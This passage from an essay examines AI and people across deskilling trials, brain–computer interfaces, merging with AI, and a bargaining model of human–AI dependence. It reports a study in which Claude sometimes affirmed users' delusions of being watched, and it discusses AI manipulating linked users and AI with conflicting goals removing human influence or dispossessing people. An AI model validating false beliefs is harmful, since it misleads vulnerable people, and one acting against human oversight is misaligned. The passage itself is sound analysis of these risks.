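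Even if the Polish figure is right, patients could still be better off with AI. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it. If a hospital gained those 12.5 percentage points whenever the AI was on and lost the Polish 6 points whenever it was off, its overall detection rate would fall only if the AI was unavailable for more than about two thirds of procedures. The countries and patients differ too much for this calculation to be exact, but it suggests that the loss matters most for hospitals that use AI irregularly or would have to give it up suddenly.

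Learners face a different problem, since they have no earlier skill to fall back on. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. One group practised mathematics with textbooks and notes, a second with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third with a version called GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor was developed with input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. When the pupils later worked without help, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only textbooks and notes. The researchers said these pupils had used the chatbot as a "crutch".

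The hints largely removed the loss. Pupils who used GPT Tutor finished the lessons knowing about as much as those who used textbooks. This is reassuring about harm, but modest for anyone who expected AI to transform education. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the trial covered only four 90-minute sessions. The model is also now several generations old. A newer one would give fewer wrong answers, but pupils who copied its correct answers would still get no practice.

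Skilled workers can fall into the same habit. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz about the ideas they had just used, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The AI group finished only slightly faster, in about 23 minutes on average compared with 25, a difference small enough to be chance, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. Anthropic published the trial and sells AI coding tools, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result.

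How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Those who asked it to explain things kept more of what they had learned than those who handed over the whole task. But the participants chose how to use it, and someone who asks why a piece of code works might have scored well without any AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes other trials, with 1,222 people, in which the harm was again concentrated among those who asked for solutions, though it also cites a 2026 trial that found the opposite of Shen and Tamkin's result. The Turkish trial is better evidence here because the researchers decided who got answers and who got hints. An employer could do the same by giving trainees an assistant that explains code and experienced staff one that writes it, provided the trainees could be kept from using the second one.

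### Judgement and attachment

People can lose many skills without much harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of navigating by the stars, which few travellers need now that they have GPS. They are more concerned about people relying on a chatbot to tell them what is true, what is right or what to do in their own lives. They call a conversation potentially disempowering if it could lead someone to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values.

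The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025, using one AI model to screen the conversations and a stronger one to grade them. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a person's view of reality, for example when Claude agreed that the government was plotting against them. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. At that rate, a hundred million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. The cases may cluster among a small number of people who return repeatedly, so a heavy user would not necessarily have one every few months.

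About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower, compared with under 1% of those on software development. In one recurring pattern, people asked what to write to a romantic partner or a date, were told the exact words, which emojis to use and when to send the message, and came back for the next one. Some later regretted what they had sent, saying "it wasn't me".

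In the delusional cases, Claude seldom introduced the delusion. A person would say he suspected that colleagues or relatives were watching him, Claude would reply with words such as "CONFIRMED", and over thirty to fifty exchanges the supposed plot would grow to include criminal networks and intelligence services. Others became convinced that they were prophets or gods. Signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, appeared in 0.048% of conversations. This is probably an undercount, since few people return to a chatbot to report what they did next.

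Sharma and colleagues also graded emotional attachment, which at its most severe meant statements like "I don't know who I am without you". Severe attachment was rare, though it occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Among conversations with the potential to disempower, signs of actual harm were more common when the person was more attached or treated Claude as an authority over him. The attachment may not have caused the harm, because loneliness or a mental health crisis could lead to both. A single transcript also cannot show whether the person would have found the same encouragement from a friend or an internet forum, or whether talking to Claude kept him from something worse.

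Two other findings make the low rates less reassuring. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot, its users or the kind of person who leaves a rating had changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its chatbot on what users approve of in the moment could make the problem worse while satisfaction ratings rise. However, it is hard to call someone disempowered if he likes handing over decisions and would still say a year later that doing so was his own business.

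### When does the relationship turn parasitic?

Hu-Bolz and Stovold described a chatbot user who becomes increasingly dependent, which resembles the case of a user who is happy but losing out. They also tried to specify when such a relationship becomes parasitic, using a mathematical game.

The game has three players: a user, a machine and the user's surroundings. Each is in one of two states. The user knows his task well ($s=1$) or poorly ($s=0$), the machine is strong ($m=1$) or weak ($m=0$), and the surroundings are complex ($e=1$) or simple ($e=0$). In each round the user sends a request $r$ and gets a reply $o$. The probability that he will know the task well in the next round is

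$$P(s'=1)=L(\omega_0+\omega_s s+\omega_a o+\omega_e e+\gamma_s s\,o)$$

where $L$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The weights $\omega$ set how strongly each factor affects him, and $\gamma_s$ lets a reply be worth more to someone who already knows the task. Similar formulas govern the machine and the surroundings. The user's reward is $u=\alpha s r^2+m$, so he gains from good requests when he knows the task and from having a strong machine. A learning program then plays many rounds and discovers which requests pay best over time.

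Hu-Bolz and Stovold call the relationship parasitic when information flows almost entirely from the user to the machine. They measure this flow by transfer entropy, which is how much one side's past helps to predict the other's next state beyond what the other's own past does. They produce the parasitic case by choosing weights that give the machine very little effect on the user and make the machine's next state depend mainly on its present one. At first the two respond to each other, but once the machine has learned to predict the user, it settles into a routine and the link between them weakens.

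This test is weaker than the word "parasitic" suggests. A parasite harms its host, but a one-way flow shows only that the machine is gaining information. A novelist who listens to strangers in a café gains information and gives none back, yet the strangers are no worse off. The weights also fit badly with the original story, in which the person comes to depend on the machine. Here the machine hardly influences the person. Dependence appears in other runs, where the machine affects the user strongly and changes slowly, and the two become closely linked.

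The model does suggest a risk in being satisfied too soon. When Hu-Bolz and Stovold doubled $\alpha$, the reward for knowing the task, the model's user settled on one kind of request sooner and stopped exploring. Someone satisfied with the first answer may likewise never discover a better question, though the researchers have not yet fitted the model's weights to real people.

### From months to decades

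The experiments are much shorter than the human–AI relationship they are used to study. Shen and Tamkin's programmers worked for a single session, and the Polish comparison covers three months before and three months after AI was introduced. Over a longer period, the results could change in either direction. At the company that He and colleagues studied, most of the gain came months after developers first adopted AI, so a one-day trial would have missed it. Loss of skill could build up just as slowly, or it could fade as people learn which parts of their work to keep practising.

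Most of the adults in these studies also learned to read, argue and do their jobs before they had AI. A surgeon who trains with AI from the first day may never learn to operate without it, and a before-and-after comparison could not detect this because she has always worked with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) comes closer to addressing this problem by following 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and distinguishing AI that replaces practice from AI that supports it. But the programmers chose how to use AI, so those who let it replace their practice may have been less committed from the start.

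In longer studies, it will also be harder to estimate what would have happened without AI. Demirer and colleagues already took their comparison group from a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately. In ten years, some professions may have no comparable group of non-users, and the people who still refuse AI will be unusual in other ways.

The short studies are therefore better at showing how a loss of skill begins than how far it goes. Pupils will probably still learn less when future machines hand them the answers, but the 17% figure applies to one school and one chatbot. The studies also take AI away from people whose workplaces otherwise stay the same. A hospital that relies on AI for twenty years may cut the training posts it no longer seems to need. If the AI then failed, the doctors would also lack the colleagues they would once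 have asked for help.

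## Would linking brains to AI let people keep up with it?

People who use AI at work mostly read its output on a screen and type or speak their replies. Some technologists think this is what holds people back, and that they would not fall so far behind AI if they could exchange thoughts with it directly. These technologists want to merge people with AI, usually through a brain–computer interface.

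### The argument for merging

In *The Merge* (2017), Altman argued that unless people destroyed themselves first, superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain–machine interfaces would all arrive. He expected conflict because two species that both want to be dominant cannot both succeed. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put people and AI on one team whose members cared about each other. Otherwise, people might turn out to be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

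Altman counted both electrodes in the brain and a very close friendship with a chatbot as merging, and he thought the merge had already begun. His evidence was that phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think. These are strange examples for an advocate to choose, because in each of them the machine steers the person. Altman admitted that he had become addicted to the internet himself and found the algorithms very hard to resist. If that was an early merge, people can be closely joined to a system without gaining any control over it.

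Elon Musk argues for linking brains to AI because he fears that AI could push people into small corners of the world, as people did to other primates after becoming much smarter than them, Axios' *Elon Musk* reports. Neuralink, the implant company he founded in 2016, has the long-term aim of "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence". He thinks phones and computers already form a third layer of the mind, on top of the brain's own layers, and that a faster connection would bind that layer more tightly to the rest. He also wants to spread intelligence widely, so that governments and large corporations don't hold it alone.

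Ray Kurzweil has long forecast that technology will soon let people go beyond the limits of their biological brains. He regards the phone as a barrier that slows people's access to AI, and in September 2026 he said, "Ultimately we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain" (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). He was speaking at the headquarters of Subsense, a brain-interface company that had just made him an adviser, so like Musk he has a professional interest in the forecast.

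Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes a milder version of the argument, that augmenting the brain is probably the only way for people to keep up with the inventions and complexity AI will bring. The augmentation might not involve surgery, since writing changed how people think without it. Headsets, or even a better way of presenting information, might be enough.

These arguments conflate the claim that a link would transform what people can do with the claim that it would keep them in charge of AI. A person with an implant might do the work of a hundred people and still be unable to keep up with a system that does the work of a million. And someone who can reliably switch a system off is in charge of it even without an implant.

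### Reading from the brain and writing to it

Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in a 2016 accident, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024. *The Merge*, a magazine profile by Vance, describes the operation. A surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Electrodes on the threads lie right against the neurons and pick up their electrical signals.

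To move a cursor, a participant tries to move his hand. The hand stays still, but neurons in the motor cortex fire much as they would if it could move. Software trained to match firing patterns to intended movements estimates what he is attempting and moves the cursor accordingly. He sees where the cursor goes and corrects it. According to Neuralink's own account, summarized in Tesla Mag (2026), participants stop thinking about the hand after a few minutes.

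Typing works in a similar way. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, a study of two people, describes an implant that detects attempted finger movements and matches them to the letters of an ordinary keyboard. A simple language model then corrects unlikely sequences. The software needed as few as 30 practice sentences, and one participant reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong. The other participant, who could no longer speak, typed more slowly, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that both used the system where they lived.

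The machine can do all this without understanding a thought, because it needs only a pattern of activity that recurs whenever the person intends the same thing. Speech is harder, because people also think of words they don't mean to say. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a speech implant has to separate the words someone is trying to say from those they are reading silently, imagining or holding back. A more sensitive device picks up more of both, so the user needs a way to confirm which words to send.

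Writing to the brain means stimulating neurons so that the person perceives or learns something useful. Researchers have given people a sense of touch from a robotic arm this way, which improved their control of it, and doctors use stimulation to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. Installing a skill would be far more difficult. In Jiang's example of piano playing, a pianist has spent years training their hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes together. A pattern of activity copied from the pianist's brain would work in a beginner's only if it happened to fit the beginner's own body and habits. Stimulation might speed up learning, but the beginner would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas, which people would mostly need to keep up with AI.

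### What the devices can do so far

According to a Reuters item on Human Progress, Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, up from the 12 it had reported in September. By late November it had more than 30. On 25 November it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study used to seek approval, in people with the paralysing disease ALS. As Silverman (2026) stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the implant is still experimental. The company has tested it on people with serious neurological conditions, so we can learn little from the results about what an implant would add for a healthy person.

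Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second. In its test, the user clicks on target squares in a grid and scores higher for speed and accuracy. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and ten such answers can single out one possibility from about a thousand, so one correct click per second on a grid of a thousand squares would be worth about 10 bits per second. Arbaugh scored 4.6 in his first research session and later 8.0, according to Neuralink (2024). Another participant, Nick, passed 10 within his first week, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that he also used his cursor to feed himself with a robotic arm. In October 2026 the company announced a new record and said it was training its software on more than 50,000 hours of participants' brain recordings, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000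 hours*.

By Neuralink's figures, a few paralysed people now match or beat an able-bodied mouse user, whom the company puts at 8 to 10 bits per second. This is a large gain for them, but the comparison depends on the company's test. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, which set a different task, mouse users reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second. The Brainfingers device needs no surgery, but the same people reached less than 0.5 bits per second with it, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to merge with AI by wearing a headset.

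The closest thing to a merge so far came in October 2026, when Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a man who had lost his speech and built him a way to summon an AI agent. He thinks of saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and Grok, a model made by Musk's company xAI, carries it out on his computer. Neuralink published no figures for speed or accuracy, according to Tesla Mag. Even if the system works well, Grok is still a separate program that receives an instruction, as it would from someone speaking aloud. Arbaugh's implant is a set of sensors, although Vance writes that he would have AI "fused right into his brain".

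Other companies are trying to connect brains to computers without threads like Neuralink's. On 15 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was investing in Merge Labs, which wants to interface with the brain "at much higher bandwidth" by combining biology, devices and AI. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's aims and founders but reports no results. Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs "in a personal capacity", so he is involved both in building the AI people might need to keep up with and in a company that would sell them a way to do so. Subsense plans to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap. So far it has run experiments on mice and shown visitors a non-working mock-up of the cap.

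### Is it the connection that makes people slow?

Musk expects implants to become much faster. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he predicts 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit, or a million bits, within five years. An implant that fast would far outpace speech and typing, but it is unclear whether a person could think of that much to say.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second. An expert typist copying a text writes 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that makes ten characters a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each character might seem to be worth five or six bits, but English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and the average letter carries only about one bit of new information.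 The typist's rate is therefore

$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}.$$

How hard she strikes each key doesn't count, since it makes no difference to the text.

By the same reckoning, a megabit per second of English would be about 200,000 words, or roughly two novels, every second. A link could fill that capacity with pictures or raw brain recordings, but the person would not have decided to express those. Expert typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which suggests that their fingers are not the main limit on their speed.

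Blindfold Rubik's cube contests test more directly whether the hands are the bottleneck, because the player first studies the cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, and studying the cube requires hardly any quick movement. Players tend to spend about equal time studying and turning, whereas studying would be much faster if the hands were the bottleneck.

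Zheng and Meister collected rates for many other activities. The last row below applies their typing calculation to the implant that reads attempted finger movements.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Following a talk in English | about 13 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorizing random binary digits | about 5 |
| Typing by implant at 22 words a minute | about 2 |

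The figure of 10 is rough, since the rates for speaking and reading are several times higher and depend on how researchers count. But a factor of four hardly matters beside Musk's forecast, which is 100,000 times higher. Bownds (2025) reports that Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the false feeling that the mind can pursue almost unlimited thoughts at once.

Critics reply that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. Neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called it "airtight" for conscious tasks but noted that including unconscious ones such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). The implant maker Paradromics calculates that describing a person's posture ten times a second, with 14 groups of joints each in any of ten positions, takes about 465 bits per second.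 An implant that tapped such signals could be very good for controlling a robot body, but it would not help anyone argue with an AI about economic policy, because the extra bits describe joint positions.

Paradromics has also reported more than 200 bits per second from its own implant, in sheep. The electrodes lay in the part of the brain that processes sound, and the test measured how much information about sounds the device could recover. Paradromics (2026) presents this as a standard way to compare devices, which is reasonable, but the information was about sounds played to the sheep, not anything they were trying to communicate. Even Angle, who runs Paradromics, accepts in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that human perception and behaviour seem to stay below 50 bits per second.

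People may still have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that no present task reveals. Jiang acknowledges that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, but also gives a reason to doubt that the hidden stream is thousands of times faster. Mammal brains grew several thousandfold in volume as they evolved, while their rhythms hardly changed, perhaps because the brain has to keep time with muscles, which work at much the same speed in every mammal. This evidence is suggestive at best. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who did not take part in Zheng and Meister's study, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit, and added that nobody really knows why it exists. Until the cause is known, it would be rash to call the limit permanent.

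Even if the limit is real, there are two better replies. The first is that people can take in information from an AI several times faster than they can send it, since they read at up to 45 bits per second and type at 10. But the eye can already deliver far more than reading uses. The light-sensitive cones of one eye can carry about 1.6 gigabits per second, and the optic nerve up to 100 megabits. Reading is slow because of how the brain processes the signal afterwards, so a second input channel would not speed it up. An implant that sends information into the brain would have to help it absorb ideas faster, and none of these companies has shown one that does.

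The second reply is that a few bits can start a lot of work. "Book the same hotel as last year" has 32 characters, so it carries about 32 bits and takes three seconds to type. The agent finds the hotel, the dates and the payment details by itself. Jiang notes that human conversation has always worked this way, because a short sentence can draw on everything the speaker and listener already share. With capable agents, 10 bits per second might be enough to direct an enormous amount of work.

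This reply defends the idea that people could become far more capable, but it leaves little for the implant to add. If three seconds of typing can start a day of machine work, saving two of those seconds is worth almost nothing to anyone with working hands. People spend their time deciding what to ask for and checking the results. At the software company He and colleagues studied, developers produced twice as many changes and people reviewed a smaller share of them. Reviewers needed more time to understand the code, and a faster way to approve it would not have given them that time.

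### Would a linked person stay in charge?

Even if engineers solve all of these problems and an implant makes people think several times faster, it might not keep them in control. The blogger niplav looked for a written account of how merging would make AI safe, found none that explained it adequately, and collected the arguments on both sides in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*.

One difficulty is that competition could push linked people out as AI improves. Two shipping companies might have AI systems that reroute their vessels all day. At one, an employee linked to the AI takes four seconds to approve each change. The other has no such employee. The first company will do better only as long as she catches mistakes that cost more than the delay, and there are fewer of these as the AI improves. In chess, overruling the program became a handicap within a few years. The Conversation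 published the same argument in a reply to Musk: people may be useful in a combined system at first, but there is less reason to include them as the technology improves. A government could require companies to keep the employee, but then the law would be keeping her in charge, and it could do that without a brain link.

A link also gives people only a one-off improvement, while the AI continues to advance. If an implant makes people $k$ times as effective and AI doubles in effectiveness every $d$ years, the implant buys them

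$$d\,\log_2 k$$

years. With AI doubling every year, a tenfold improvement in people would last about three years and four months. The assumption of steady doubling is crude, and three years could be valuable if people used them to solve the underlying problem. But Musk himself told Axios that a linear response to an exponential threat will probably lose. He was complaining about regulation, yet his own remedy is a single step unless people can keep upgrading their brains as fast as companies upgrade their models.

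If an AI's goals conflict with its user's, a link that lets it write to his nervous system could also let it manipulate him more directly than conversation does. niplav argues that people have a long evolutionary history of resisting manipulation by speech, but none of resisting manipulation of their neurons. An oppressive government could abuse the same access. An implant that only reads brain activity would avoid this danger, though the AI could still learn a good deal about the user's psychology from it. This safer implant would also do less to help people keep up with AI, because they couldn't hope to receive knowledge directly through it.

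Musk hopes the AI would not feel like an outsider. The writer Tim Urban, whom niplav quotes, compared this to hunger, which comes from an old part of the brain, the limbic system. People say "I'm hungry" and don't blame their limbic system. An answer from the AI would likewise feel like one's own idea, and a disagreement with it like an inner debate. niplav objects that the limbic system is not a more intelligent planner with different goals from the rest of the brain. Another problem is that people would find it harder to tell which ideas came from the AI. People who distrust a chatbot's advice at least know where it came from, but the better the merge worked by Musk's standard, the more the AI's advice would feel like their own thinking.

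So a merge seems to need an AI that is already aligned. An AI whose goals conflict with its user's has a reason to remove his influence if he can interfere. If it already shares his interests, he can work with it safely through a keyboard. Altman's team "where all members care about the well-being of everyone else" has the same gap, because connecting a person to an AI does not make either care about the other. niplav's version of the argument assumes an AI that pursues its goals as far as it can, and real systems may be less single-minded. But relying on that to defend merging is also an assumption about the AI's goals.

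A link might instead help people align AI. They could react to proposed outcomes as the AI considered them, giving it far more information about what they value than typed ratings do. Or a human brain could do the long-term planning, while the AI handled short tasks that leave less room for dangerous schemes. These are the most promising uses of a link for safety, but users would still need time to understand what they were judging, and there may be no single place in the brain that holds a person's values. Most of this work can begin with a keyboard, so slow progress on implants is no reason to delay it.

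Musk could also answer that a merge is meant to stop a few institutions from monopolizing AI, whether or not it controls the AI. That is a worthwhile aim, and a world in which everybody had a capable AI might be safer from tyranny than one in which only governments did. But an implant is an odd way to pursue it, because the man who thinks "Hey Neuralink" depends on one of Musk's companies for the device and on another for the agent that responds.

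### Making people smarter first

The case is stronger for enhancement that doesn't involve merging with a superhuman AI. People could raise human intelligence before anyone builds such a system, and the enhanced people could then work out how to build it safely, or whether to build it at all.

niplav lists several ways in which implants might help. They could give people more reliable long-term memory, or let them hold eleven items in mind at once instead of the usual seven. People might send each other a complicated idea whole, without spending an afternoon explaining it. If such gains went far enough, the enhanced people might find a solution to alignment that has escaped everybody else, or do the work for which others wanted superhuman AI. They would also start with ordinary human attachments and a human sense of what matters. Nobody can say the same of a newly trained machine with much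 confidence.

This avoids the objection about competition, since enhanced people need only finish their work before they have to compete with AI. But enhancement would have to come very soon. Neuralink's best participants can move a cursor about as well as a mouse user, and one of the company's planned improvements is to go from about 1,000 electrodes to 3,000. Nobody knows whether electrodes would make a healthy person more intelligent. Genetic enhancement, which Altman also expected, would take at least two decades to produce an adult scientist if it began with embryos. Unless AI progresses much more slowly than its developers expect, enhancement can come first only if they agree to wait. People who favour it as a safety strategy therefore need the slowdown that a merge was supposed to make unnecessary, though Altman thought the process "probably cannot be stopped".

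Smarter people might not use their abilities to make AI safer, either. As niplav observes, many of those who build risky AI systems are extremely intelligent, and an implant on general sale would help them as much as it helped the people trying to make AI safe. It would improve safety only if it also made people wiser, or if safety researchers got it first. But enhancing a small, chosen group carries the familiar danger that power corrupts them. Collecting these arguments led niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, to raise a private estimate of the value of implant research by a factor of about 1.5, but niplav still preferred interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems. That preference seems reasonable, because interpretability researchers can work on the systems that exist now.

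### Would it still be the same person?

If a person contributes 10 bits per second to a linked mind and the machine does everything else, the pair might keep up with any AI, but the person would hardly affect the result. To increase her contribution, engineers would have to replace slow parts of her brain with faster ones. The American philosopher Susan Schneider warns in *Artificial You* (2019) that a person might not survive this replacement.

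Many enthusiasts for merging think of a person as a pattern of information, like software, that could run on chips as well as on neurons. Schneider points out that any enhancement worth having would change that pattern by altering how the person remembers and reasons, and perhaps what she cares about. If she is the pattern, a large enough change ends her and leaves a successor with her name, and the same happens if she is a particular living brain and enough of it is replaced. Asking the successor would not settle whether she had survived, because the successor would remember the operation and report that it had gone well.

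The usual reply is that people survive great changes if they happen gradually. A woman of sixty has few of the beliefs, skills or wishes she had at six, yet she is the same person. If each replacement changed her no more than an ordinary year of growing up, it is hard to see which one would be fatal. This is a good answer to the claim that the first chip would kill her. It is less convincing about the whole series, because dementia also advances by small steps, and relatives sometimes feel they have lost someone long before that person dies.

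In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that minds already extend beyond the skull. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as other people consult their memory. Clark and Chalmers considered the notebook part of his mind because he always has it with him, can use it easily and trusts what he finds in it. On this view, an AI link could add to a person's mind while leaving the brain as it was, and Schneider's worry about replacement would not arise.

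But Otto wrote his notebook himself, whereas an AI composes new entries, and the company that runs it can change how it does this overnight. If the system is part of the user's mind, each software update alters her mind, and cancelling her subscription removes part of it. Someone who accepts the extended mind thesis therefore has more reason to worry about who owns the link.

Today's implants raise these questions only in a small way, such as when a typing system's language model changes the letters a person tried to type. Jiang argues that law and ordinary life treat a statement as someone's own if she can recognize, confirm and take responsibility for it. A corrected spelling easily passes that test. It is less clear whether an opinion would pass if the AI composed it and she only approved it.

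## Would people and AI go on needing each other?

Licklider's fig tree and wasp stay together because each would die out without the other. Some people hope that mutual need will also keep people and AI together. If AI systems continue to depend on human workers, institutions and infrastructure, they will have reason to treat people well whatever their goals are. People could then live well alongside AI without first solving alignment, which merging left unsolved.

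Mohseni tested this hope with a mathematical model and concluded that mutual need cannot replace alignment once AI becomes capable enough. A reader can check the main results by hand, but it is harder to say whether AI will develop as he assumes.

### Why the need might last

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks people could keep well-paid jobs because the amount of AI is limited. His argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain by trading even with someone who does everything better. Suppose an AI could design a better garden than any gardener, but the chips it runs on could earn £1,000 an hour doing legal work. It makes sense to pay a gardener £20 an hour and keep the chips on the legal work. But, as Mohseni notes, Smith allows that if companies can turn energy into more computing, it might be profitable to starve people to run more AI.

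The economist Erik Brynjolfsson adds that people who remain "indispensable for value creation" keep bargaining power in politics as well as at work. Sam Altman expects people to have a lasting advantage over AI because they care about other people. That could protect a nurse whose patients want a human at the bedside, but it gives an AI no reason to need her.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to remain subordinate however intelligent it becomes, because people set its goals. Setting those goals reliably would require solving alignment, so his prediction depends on it.

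Others would rely on law. The economist Robin Hanson argues that a law everyone accepts matters more than shared values, and that people could retire on income from what they own. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would give AI systems the right to hold property and make contracts. An AI that expected to profit from future trade with people would then have a reason to keep its word. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable systems from this argument, because those "may simply not need anything from humans".

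### A bargain can be worse than never meeting

In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, which stands for land, energy, materials and anything else that both can use. At first, he treats all AI systems as one party.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x$ | People's share of the resources |
| $s$ | How productive resources are in people's hands (1 before AI) |
| $\kappa$ | The AI's capability: what it achieves towards its goal with each unit of resources |
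| $\theta$ | The AI's independence: the fraction of that productivity it keeps without people's help |
| $\alpha$ | The AI's alignment: the weight it gives to people's wellbeing, from 0 to 1 |
| $\bar{x}$ | The share that keeps human work and institutions going |
| $x_h$ | The share that leaves people as well off as before AI |

People's wellbeing is $u_H(x)=1-e^{-sx}$, where $x$ is their share of resources and $s$ is how productive those resources are. Each extra unit of resources helps them less than the last. Before AI, people had all the resources and $s$ was 1, so their baseline wellbeing was $1-e^{-1}$, or about 0.632. They reach that baseline whenever $sx=1$, so as AI raises $s$, the share they need falls to $x_h=1/s$. If AI makes resources five times as productive, people need only a fifth of them to live as well as before.

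The AI's output depends on whether people get enough to go on working:

$$G(x)=\begin{cases}\kappa(1-x) & \text{if } x\ge\bar{x}\\ \theta\kappa(1-x) & \text{if } x<\bar{x}\end{cases}$$

Its payoff is $u_A(x)=(1-\alpha)G(x)+\alpha u_H(x)$. An AI with $\alpha=0$ gives people resources only to keep them working.

The two sides then bargain. Neither will accept less than it would get if the talks failed, which economists call its disagreement point. But a side's disagreement point can be worse than what it had before the two met. A shopkeeper who pays protection money is better off than if he refused and the gang broke his windows, but worse off than if the gang had never come to town. People could likewise accept a peaceful deal that leaves them poorer than before AI, because a breakdown would leave them poorer still. That could happen even without a war, if AI systems outbid people for land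 and energy.

If talks fail, people lose a fraction $\delta$ of their old wellbeing, so their disagreement point is $d_H=(1-\delta)\times0.632$. The agreed share is the one that maximizes

$$(u_H-d_H)^{1-p}\,(u_A-d_A)^{p}$$

where $d_A$ is the AI's disagreement point and $p$ is its bargaining power, which covers advantages such as patience and speed. Nothing in this formula keeps people above their old baseline.

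### How long could exchange protect people?

Suppose the AI cares nothing for people. Without them, it keeps all the resources and produces $\kappa\theta$. If it gives them a share $x$ that keeps them working, it produces $\kappa(1-x)$, so it gains only if $x$ is below $1-\theta$. People gain only if $x$ is above $x_h$, and their work continues only if $x$ is at least $\bar{x}$. A deal that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

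$$\theta<1-\max(\bar{x},x_h).$$

If $s=5$ and $\bar{x}=0.1$, then $x_h=0.2$, and both sides can be better off only if the AI's independence, $\theta$, is below 0.8. At $\theta=0.5$, both are better off if people get any share of the resources between 0.2 and 0.5. At $\theta=0.85$, the AI would give up at most 0.15 of the resources, and even that would leave people's wellbeing at about 0.53, a sixth below the baseline.

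The condition for trade doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, because capability multiplies its output with and without people's help by the same factor. An AI could become a thousand times as productive and still have reason to trade with people, as long as it needed them as much as before.

Even an AI that needs people badly might leave them badly off. The only employer in a remote town needs its workers but can pay them just enough to keep them coming in. If the AI has all the bargaining power, people get the higher of their disagreement payoff and whatever keeps them working. If a breakdown would take away half their old wellbeing, then with the figures above they would end up at 0.39 instead of 0.63, even if the AI could produce nothing without them. On Mohseni's illustrative path for the transition, which has slightly different figures, a mutually beneficial deal remains possible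 until $\theta$ reaches 0.67. But exchange already stops protecting people at about 0.34, because the AI's bargaining power has grown by then.

People might also protect themselves by threatening to cause damage. If the AI no longer needs them, it will leave them above their baseline only if a conflict would destroy more than a fraction $x_h$ of its greatest possible output (a fifth in the example). The threat weakens as AI becomes more capable, because the same sabotage destroys a smaller fraction of what it can produce. And because the AI would do better if people did not exist, this would be deterrence, and a friendly relationship would be hard to build on it.

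### If only the AI's goals protect people

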